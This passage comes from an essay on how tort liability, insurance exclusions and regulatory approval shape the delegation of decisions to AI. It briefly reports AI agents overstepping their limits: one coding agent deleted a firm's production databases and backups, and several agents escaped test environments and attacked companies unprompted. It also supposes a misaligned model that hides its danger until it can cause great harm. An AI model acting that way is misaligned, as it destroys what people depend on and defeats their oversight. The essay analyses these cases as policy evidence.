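She also has to decide whom to sue. The property company deployed the agent, but it may have bought the repair software from a vendor, which built it on an AI developer's model. Her lawyers would probably name all three and let the court divide the blame. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents for this, and that developer and deployer both shape what a model does.

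### Negligence, employees and defective products

The tenant's claim rests on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, a company owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even those with whom it has no contract. Developers of the most advanced models therefore already face a considerable risk of liability if they carelessly build, store or release a system that injures people or damages property.

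In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care. A precaution is due if it costs less than the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Applied to human review, the test makes a deployer negligent if it drops a review when

*r* < *D* · (*p* − *p′*)

A deployer that bore all the damage would keep the review under the same condition. Negligence law therefore gives deployers the right incentive in principle, provided that victims sue and courts can estimate the error rates.

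The tenant would have an easier case if a careless clerk had misfiled the message. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the company would be liable. The tenant has to show that the company itself was at fault, for example in how it tested the agent. A company might therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with an agent that makes the same mistakes, which is the opposite of what the sceptics' argument requires. Courts can prevent this by treating the software's output as the company's own act.

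Under strict product liability, manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful they were. The claimant still has to prove the defect. This is simple for a boiler with a cracked weld, because the boiler departs from its design. An AI agent that misreads one message in a thousand may be working as designed, so the claimant would have to prove that the design itself is defective. Many American courts would then require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and the argument starts to resemble one about negligence. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product at all. A bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would define AI systems as products in liability cases.

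The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much a firm delegates, as well as how carefully. In the earlier example, the system made one $10,000 error in 1,000 decisions, and a $20 review was worth only $5. Under Hand's test, the deployer could therefore drop the review and owe nothing for the errors that followed. A strictly liable deployer would also drop the review, but would owe an average of $10 per decision. If the system saved only $8 per decision, the deployer would be better off not using it.

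### What courts have decided

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this defence. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but they could use its reasoning to hold a firm responsible for what its software tells customers, as it would be for what a clerk tells them.

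*Benavides v. Tesla* involved far more money. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV whose owners were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Claims Journal (2026) reports that jurors found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. They put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

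Tesla's *φ* therefore depends heavily on the punitive award, which raises what the company pays from a third of the loss to almost twice the loss. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the appeal court to vacate the verdict, calling the punitive damages excessive and objecting to a duty to fit non-standard safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for reversal.

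McGee was supposed to be supervising the car, and the jury placed most of the blame on him but still made the developer pay damages. If the verdict stands, developers cannot assume that having a person nominally in charge will protect them from liability, and they have a reason to design systems that people can realistically supervise.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday was the software vendor, not the employer rejecting him, so the court had to find another basis for the claim. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent" (a company acting for another, not an AI agent) under anti-discrimination law, because they had plausibly delegated to it their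 traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This argument becomes stronger as a vendor's software takes over more of the decision.

In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide collective claim. Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but disadvantage older people more. HR Dive traces this argument to rulings by two federal appeal courts. In June 2026 the company also had to face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The rulings in Mobley's case let the claims proceed but do not establish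 that Workday discriminated against anyone.

### Laws and bills

California has a statute against arguments like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, so the property company could still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the mistake, or that the boiler's installer was more to blame. The tenant would still have to prove negligence.

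The European Union has gone further for physical injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. These rules address the hardest parts of the tenant's claim. They do not help a rejected job applicant, because the directive compensates people for injury, damaged private property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss.

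In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have covered more of these claims. It would have made causation easier to prove for claimants who could show that a developer or deployer had been at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims whose claims fall outside the product rules must rely on national law, which varies between member states.

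Eastland reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a Senate hearing at which law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law's ability to adapt to new situations. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, and warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors have to prove intent. Commenters told the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, that they wanted more clarity about how existing law applies to AI.

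Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Under Hawley's plan, the developer would pay for reckless design and the user for reckless deployment. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

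The draft SAFE AI Act includes liability in a much broader set of federal safety rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a clause that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A hospital could hold the developer of an agent that broke into its systems liable, even if the hospital had never dealt with that developer. As of 4 December 2026, the proposal was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

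### Effects before any judgment

Few disputes reach a verdict, but liability can change what a firm does long before that. A legal department that expects a lawsuit can insist on human review or keep an AI agent away from customers. It can also refuse to buy a system unless the vendor keeps records and promises to cover certain losses. Since lawyers tend to get more blame for a lawsuit than credit for an efficient new process, they may be more cautious than the expected damages justify.

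Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, adds to the pressure. Electrek argues that the Tesla verdict matters because the jury saw internal evidence and could compare it with the company's marketing. If a firm measured its agent's error rate, calculated that review was worth its cost and dropped it anyway, its records would give the claimant strong evidence.

This could also encourage a firm not to measure the error rate at all. By contrast, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers, because they can show a court what they did. Both incentives probably operate, and which is stronger depends on whether the records would show that the firm took care.

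Most firms prefer to settle. If a firm faces a $1 million claim with a 30% chance of losing, and a trial would cost it $200,000, it saves money on average by settling for anything under $500,000. That limit is higher than the $300,000 it would pay in damages on average, so even weak cases can be expensive. However, a settlement creates no precedent, and other firms learn little from a confidential one about which kinds of delegation are dangerous.

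The lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, shows how liability can influence a company's conduct. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a Florida judge let most of her claims proceed and was willing to treat the app as a product. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025 and agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case. It was also facing regulators and legislators at the time, so the lawsuit does not fully explain the change, and the case concerned a consumer product more than a delegated decision.

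The evidence on delegation has the same problem. The survey of doctors that Narayanan and Kapoor cite cannot separate the effect of malpractice liability from that of professional codes and device regulation. Eastland describes Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines using AI agents for a growing range of tasks while it remains unsettled who pays for any harm. This suggests that the risk of lawsuits is not a strong deterrent, though nobody knows how much more these firms would have delegated without it.

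The small-aircraft industry shows that liability can slow a technology. American production of small aircraft collapsed in the 1980s. Manufacturers blamed product liability, though a recession and a glut of used planes also contributed. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and resumed after Congress passed a law in 1994 limiting lawsuits over older aircraft. AI companies that find liability too expensive can also ask legislators to reduce it. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

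### Harm that goes uncompensated

Causation is often the weakest point of a claim. The tenant has a dated message and a hospital record, but a job applicant usually has only a rejection email. She may not know that software made the decision, and she cannot see how it ranked other applicants. Even with the records, she would have to show that a lawful process would have treated her better. Plaintiffs like Mobley avoid this problem by looking for a pattern across many applicants, which takes years and a lot of money.

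Courts in many countries also limit negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Hawley gave the example of an AI system that shuts down a bank so that people cannot get at their money. The bank's customers may have a claim in contract, but a café that loses a day's trade because nobody nearby can pay usually has no claim. *Moffatt* fell within an exception for people who rely on careless statements, which is one reason it is a poor guide to cases where an agent causes wider financial disruption.

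Other harms are spread too thinly for any one person to sue. If an AI agent overcharges ten million customers by $5 each, the total is $50 million, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $5. A class action can combine their claims unless they have agreed to individual arbitration, as many consumer contracts require. Disempowerment is the extreme case. If a society gradually lost the ability to correct its institutions, no one would have a specific injury to sue over, and no single defendant would have caused the loss.

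Contracts can also shift losses. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for an AI agent that does $5 million of damage to its business, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The developer then bears 1% of the loss and the firm bears 99%. This may encourage the firm to check the agent's work, but it weakens the developer's incentive to build a more dependable agent. If the firm limits its own liability to customers in a similar way, neither company has much reason to be careful.

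The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has drafted a model bill that would bar developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, from shifting their liability to other firms through business contracts. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, each according to its contribution to the harm. A second model bill, limited to catastrophic harm, would place strict liability on frontier developers and exempt deployers from it. The institute says this bill would also make a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions.

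Exempting deployers protects small firms from ruin, but it gives deployers less reason to keep human review. The bill leaves negligence law in place, so a careless deployer could still be liable. A developer could also require review as a condition of use, but it would then have to check that thousands of customers were complying.

### When the damage is larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. As the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986, such a firm takes too little care even if courts are perfect, because other people bear any damage beyond the value of its assets.

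A firm worth $1 billion might run a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society would be $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). The firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would be $1 million (0.001 × $1 billion).

| Firm's assets | Firm's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Share borne by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
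| $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to society, but the $1 billion firm would pay no more than $500,000 for it. Raising the damages to $10 trillion would not change how much the firm would pay, since it would go bankrupt either way.

After a catastrophe, the larger firms in the table could pay victims far less than their size suggests, because much of a developer's market value consists of expected profits that would vanish. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, and a company can place a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets of its own. Some disasters would also leave no working court in which to bring a claim. Liability is therefore weakest for the outcomes that worry people most about delegation, even if it works well for minor errors such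 as misfiled repair requests.

### Weil's remedy

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), he argued that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) sets out the full scheme, which adds compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses.

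Weil defines a near miss as an accident that was small enough to compensate but could easily have been a disaster. For example, an agent might break into a company's computers to finish a task, do $10 million of damage and stop there. Ordinary damages would cover the $10 million. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked and could never have paid for. Unlike most punitive damages, these would not require proof of malice or recklessness.

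The size of the award follows from the gap in the table. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe, *D* its damage, *A* the firm's assets and *N* the chance that the same danger shows itself in a near miss. Leaving the ordinary damages aside, the award that makes the firm's expected payments equal to society's expected loss is

*P* · (*D* − *A*) / *N*

For the $100 billion firm, the gap is $900 million. If there is a 1-in-10 chance of a near miss, the award is $9 billion, which the firm could pay. The firm would then have good reason to spend heavily on preventing both the near miss and the catastrophe.

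The scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss fell below about 0.9%, the punitive award would exceed the $100 billion firm's assets, making the firm judgment-proof against that award too. For the $1 billion firm, the award would take nearly everything it owned even if a near miss were certain. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near miss.

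Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A jury that put *P* at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the $9 billion award to $90 million, and expert witnesses could defend either estimate. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that ignoring the risk amounts to setting *P* at zero, which is surely wrong as well. But a developer would still not know which award to expect, and the proposal relies on that expectation to change the developer's behaviour.

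American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. A punitive award of $9 billion on top of $10 million in compensatory damages would be 900 times as large. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe. The punitive award against Tesla was less than five times its share of the compensatory damages, and business groups are already attacking it as excessive.

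Large penalties for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. Eastland reports that in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. A developer that might owe billions for reporting an incident honestly would be tempted to describe it as less serious. Weil's scheme would therefore need inspectors or protected whistleblowers to work well.

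Another objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models do but collect only part of the good. A model that helps thousands of small firms creates value that its developer cannot charge for, so full liability could keep some useful systems off the market. Governments could subsidize such systems, though they would have to identify them. People who want to slow delegation may welcome having fewer systems, but strict liability is a clumsy way to select which ones to discourage, because it deters a medical model and a spam generator equally if their developers face the same expected damages.

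Compulsory insurance is meant to deter firms that punitive damages cannot. If the $1 billion firm had to carry $100 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $100 million and would charge at least that much. The firm would then pay each year for a risk it could previously ignore. Some American states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance for punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change the law before insurance could cover those damages. The premium would encourage caution only if it fell when the firm took more care. To set such a premium, an insurer would need to know how likely the disaster was and which precautions made it less likely. It would also need enough money to pay the claim.

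## What insurers will and will not cover

Weil's scheme would force AI developers to buy insurance, but many firms that use AI already have liability cover, to protect themselves or because a lender or customer requires it. Their insurers could limit delegation without any new law by refusing to cover an AI system's errors, charging more or requiring human review. A firm that cannot get cover has to pay for any losses itself or give up the activity.

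How insurance affects delegation depends on the policy's terms. In the high-stakes case from the review calculation, each decision has a 1% chance of a $10,000 error, and a $20 review halves that chance. The table shows what the review is worth to a firm that is legally liable for the whole loss.

| Insurance terms | Worth of a review to the firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Errors covered, same premium with or without review | $0 | dropped |
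| Errors covered, premium falls by the expected saving if the firm reviews | $50 | kept |
| Errors excluded | $50 | kept |
| Errors covered only if a person reviewed the decision, same premium either way | $100 | kept |

In the last row, a firm that skips the review loses its cover for every error, including those a reviewer would have missed. The exclusion in the third row works only if the firm knows about it. A firm that wrongly believes it is covered will act as in the first row and drop the review.

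### Silent AI

Until recently, few policies mentioned AI. The property company whose agent misfiled the tenant's message would probably have had a general liability policy, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It would not have excluded an injury involving software, so the insurer would have paid. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI", in which the insurer carries a risk it never considered when it set the premium.

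Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary policies were covering data breaches nobody had priced. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses. Insurers added exclusions to ordinary policies and sold separate cyber cover, a market worth nearly $15 billion last year. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance grew up before insurers had a long record of claims. They worked from imagined scenarios and limited how much they could lose through any one supplier. Exclusions for AI may likewise be a step towards specialist cover.

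AI is harder to separate from other risks, however. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or just part of the background. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh thinks it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

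### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, with an edition date of January 2026. Insurers can choose which customers' policies to add them to.

The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some copyright claims. Under this form, the property company's insurer could refuse to pay for the tenant's poisoning. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would still have to pay her. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and completed work. It removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and would affect a heating contractor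 whose AI-assisted repair failed after the job was finished.

All three exclusions use the same definition of generative AI, which appears in the text of CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025). It covers any machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. A chatbot that only drafts letters meets this definition, but the old regressions that Narayanan and Kapoor found being used to score defendants and patients probably do not, unless a court counts a score as a "response". The exclusions therefore do little to restrain some of the oldest kinds of delegation.

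The exclusions also make no exception for human review. They apply to any injury "arising out of" generative AI, however small its part in the work. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Even if the project's staff had checked and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied. Review is still worthwhile, because the contractor now bears the cost of any error, but it does not restore cover. Courts have not yet settled how broadly to interpret "arising out of" in these exclusions.

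W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the managers of pension and benefit plans. The Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the wording in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusion removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, so it isn't limited to generative AI. According to Carrier Management, it also applies to claims about a company's own AI policies and procedures, or its failure to spot AI-generated material from others. Directors could have no cover if shareholders sued them for supervising an AI system badly.

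#### How many insurers use them

Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that state-level records of generative AI exclusions rose from none in mid-2025 to 4,078 by 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and every state except Minnesota had at least one. Regulators approved more than 80% of the exclusion requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to reporting by The Information that PYMNTS summarises in *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

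These numbers overstate how many customers have lost cover. An insurer files a form to get permission to use it, and *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", describes such filings as a tool that insurers may hold in reserve. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, but not all use them, as Phillips (2026) notes in *Viewpoint*. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Carrier Management he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Competition also discourages broad exclusions, since a customer who uses AI everywhere can move to an insurer that leaves them out.

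About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay out once a loss has used up the ordinary policy. If insurers apply these exclusions, firms will lose protection against their largest losses first.

### When there is no attacker

A cyber policy might not pay when an AI agent that a company has let into its systems causes a loss, because cyber policies usually assume that someone has entered without permission. Salangsang (2026) shows this in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* with the case of a company called PocketOS. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used a valid access token with more permissions than it needed, and nobody had hacked the company.

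General liability insurance covers harm to other people, so it would not pay PocketOS to rebuild its own records, and the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. If customers sued, the company might turn to technology errors-and-omissions cover, which insures technology firms against claims over faulty work. That policy might also contain an AI exclusion.

Cyber insurers have mostly responded to AI agents by clarifying their policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without being instructed to, though no damage was reported. Reuters then interviewed executives and analysts for *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), which describes MSIG, QBE and Beazley reviewing and adapting their wording. QBE treats AI as amplifying existing risks, and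 still pays if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley is developing new cover. MSIG's head of cyber for North America expects to keep revising policy language as AI learns to find and exploit weaknesses by itself.

The hardest case for these insurers is an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Some may classify this as a non-cyber event and decline to pay. Delegation produces this kind of loss, so a firm's cyber policy may cover less of what can go wrong as the firm gives an agent more authority.

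### Correlated failure

An insurer can cope with frequent losses if they are independent. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects 100 losses, costing $100 million. If each firm's loss has nothing to do with the others, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

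Claims would exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with modest reserves is safe.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in that model which would hit every firm at once. Each firm still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. This is an example of correlated failure, in which one fault causes losses in many places at once.

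| Source of the 1% risk | Average yearly cost | Standard deviation | Cost if the shared fault occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults at each firm | $100 million | $10 million | – |
| One tenth from a shared fault | about $100 million | about $310 million | $10 billion |
| All from a shared fault | $100 million | about $1 billion | $10 billion |

An insurer charging $12,000 a policy would collect $120 million a year. It would need 83 years of premiums to pay for the shared fault, which has a 57% chance of occurring within that time. Selling more policies would not help, because doubling their number would double the worst loss from a shared fault along with the premiums. If the losses were independent, doubling the number of policies would raise the standard deviation by only about 41%. The middle row shows that even a small shared risk outweighs the other risks.

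A record of few claims is also poor evidence of safety. Marsh's chief executive told analysts in October 2026 that there had been very few AI claims, and that the industry still needed to understand how the risks add up. When the fault is fully shared, there is a 95% chance of no claims in five years.

Real portfolios are less extreme, because firms use a model in different ways and a developer may fix a fault before it reaches everyone. Leung and colleagues still regard dependence on a few underlying models as the only truly new problem for insurers among the AI risks they studied. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake. A fault inside one firm can also cause many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run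 of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers can protect themselves by capping their total payments for AI losses or by excluding events that affect many customers at once. Some already have such exclusions, and others are discussing them. A misaligned model running in thousands of firms would expose insurers to this kind of event. Insurers therefore have the most reason to refuse cover for the failures that matter most to the argument about human control. A refusal would limit delegation to AI only if the firms using the model noticed it and changed their plans.

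### Specialist cover

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re's aiSure, offered since 2018, insures against a model performing worse than promised, for example because the data it is used on have come to differ from its training data. Armilla launched a product with Lloyd's backing in April 2025 that covers underperformance and false or misleading outputs. AXA XL has added generative AI cover to its cyber insurance.

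Newer entrants aim at businesses that use other companies' models. Testudo's policy covers financial loss, injury or property damage that AI outputs cause to customers and other third parties, as well as claims over copyright, defamation and leaked data. Testudo expects to sell to firms with customer-service chatbots or automated internal tasks. At launch, it would not insure companies that develop generative AI or customise it for sale. These are the firms best placed to prevent a shared fault.

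Insurers vary in what they check before cover begins. An insurer needs test results and an agreed threshold to guarantee a model's performance. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another newcomer, combines insurance with audits against a safety standard that it helped to create. Testudo promised no invasive audits.

Insurers can offer these products without requiring human review. A performance guarantee can pay according to the model's measured accuracy, whether or not a person checks each output, and Testudo designed its policy with automated tasks in mind. Individual contracts may still require human review. Zhu argues that insurers should base their prices on how much authority a firm gives an agent, what the agent can change, and which actions need approval first. The same model would then cost little to insure as a drafting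 assistant and much more if it could make payments. A firm priced this way would fall in the second row of the insurance table, where review lowers the premium.

Insurance that covers AI often has low limits. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's research body, finds that insurers who extend existing policies to generative AI typically add conditions or sublimits, which are lower caps for one type of loss. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. A low cap leaves the firm less protected and gives the insurer less reason to promote safety, because the insurer gains nothing by preventing the part of a loss above the cap.

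Leung and colleagues found 14 products and endorsements that explicitly covered some AI risk. They worked mainly from public descriptions, so the contracts may cover less than advertised.

### Whether exclusions slow deployment

Exclusions can stop a firm from using AI even if it is willing to take the risk. Public agencies often require contractors to carry standard liability insurance, and Gallagher warns that an AI exclusion may leave a contractor with less cover than its contract requires. The contractor then has to find another insurer, persuade the agency to accept the gap, or keep AI out of the project. Insurers may also gain influence through the questions they ask at renewal. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Chubb CEO Greenberg* that Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, expects exclusions, separate AI cover and certification standards for managing AI agents to develop together. If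 certification required limits on what an agent could do, firms would have to accept those limits to get insurance.

So far this is mostly a forecast, and the available figures on AI use suggest the opposite. Rosanes cites a survey in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. During roughly the same period, insurers filed thousands of exclusions, nearly all for policy types that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. The review of state filings found no state-licensed insurer offering standalone cover to replace what contractors were losing. Phillips quotes McKinsey figures showing that 88% of organisations across the economy regularly use AI in at least one part of their business.

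Many of these firms may not know that their cover has changed. Large construction companies employ risk managers to watch for new exclusions, but small contractors depend on their brokers. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers sometimes narrow cover by revising definitions, which a customer may notice only after making a claim. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

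Other firms keep delegating decisions to AI even when they know their insurance excludes the resulting losses. A large company can set up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its parent, to pay for these losses. This spreads the cost over time but leaves it within the group, so the company still has a reason to prevent errors, even if it decides that delegation is worth the risk.

The adoption figures are imperfect evidence of whether exclusions slow AI use. Contractors mostly use AI for estimates and bids, which a person may well check before sending. Policies usually last a year, so some firms have yet to receive the new terms, and nobody knows how quickly AI use would have grown without the exclusions. But if exclusions strongly discouraged AI use, adoption among contractors should have slowed visibly, and it has not. So far, exclusions seem to have done more to shift losses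 from insurers to firms than to keep decisions with people.

Affordable cover could speed up delegation. The Geneva Association (2025) surveyed 600 people who help to buy corporate insurance in the six largest markets, and more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Some of their companies may be holding back until they can get it. If insurers then charge a flat premium and ask few questions, a firm has little financial reason to pay for review. Premiums based on claims would favour review only while it prevented enough errors. Insurers' data on self-driving cars already suggest that an unsupervised system can produce fewer claims than a supervised one. Once that happened, a firm that had delegated would pay a lower premium.

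## Approval by regulators before an AI system may decide

Liability and insurance change the cost of delegating decisions to AI, but a firm will still delegate if it expects to save enough. A regulator can forbid delegation regardless of the savings. For example, if only a licensed physician may prescribe, a clinic has to pay $20 for a physician's review even when the review is worth $5.

Approval also acts before anyone is hurt. The tenant with the leaking boiler could sue only after she had been poisoned, and she then had to prove fault and causation. A regulator can make the company show in advance that its system works, so it matters less whether victims sue or whether the company could pay them. But the regulator has to judge the system before it has been used in many real cases. Mistaken delays are hard to see, because the patients whom a delayed system would have helped rarely find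 out. Officials get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, which probably makes them slower than the risks alone would justify.

### Clearing a medical device

In the United States, a company that sells software to diagnose or treat disease usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most AI devices, it files a 510(k), a submission that describes the software's purpose and how it works, and includes test results to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The tests often use stored scans and do not follow patients. A device with no such predecessor goes through a fuller review called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

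Regulators clear an AI system for a stated use. A company with clearance for a program that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist may not market it as a program that reads scans without one. To do that, the company has to submit new evidence to the regulator.

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list had passed 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. Only a handful make a diagnosis themselves rather than assist a clinician. The FDA authorised the first of these, IDx-DR, in 2018 to detect eye damage caused by diabetes. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients in ten primary-care clinics, the setting in which doctors would use it. It detected about 87% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. Patients with a positive result go to an eye doctor, so the software's decision is final only when it finds nothing. It would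 wrongly tell roughly one in eight people with the disease that they could wait a year for their next test.

The small number of medical AI devices that decide without a doctor could mean that approval is a serious obstacle, but companies may have other reasons to keep the doctor, who takes on much of the liability and whose work health insurers already pay for. The FDA does not refuse autonomy on principle, since for years it has let automated insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change.

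American law also gives companies an incentive to keep human review. In 2016 Congress exempted some software from medical device regulation if it advises a health professional who can independently check the reasons for the advice. A vendor can therefore sometimes avoid clearance by leaving the decision, at least formally, to a doctor.

### The European Union's oversight duty

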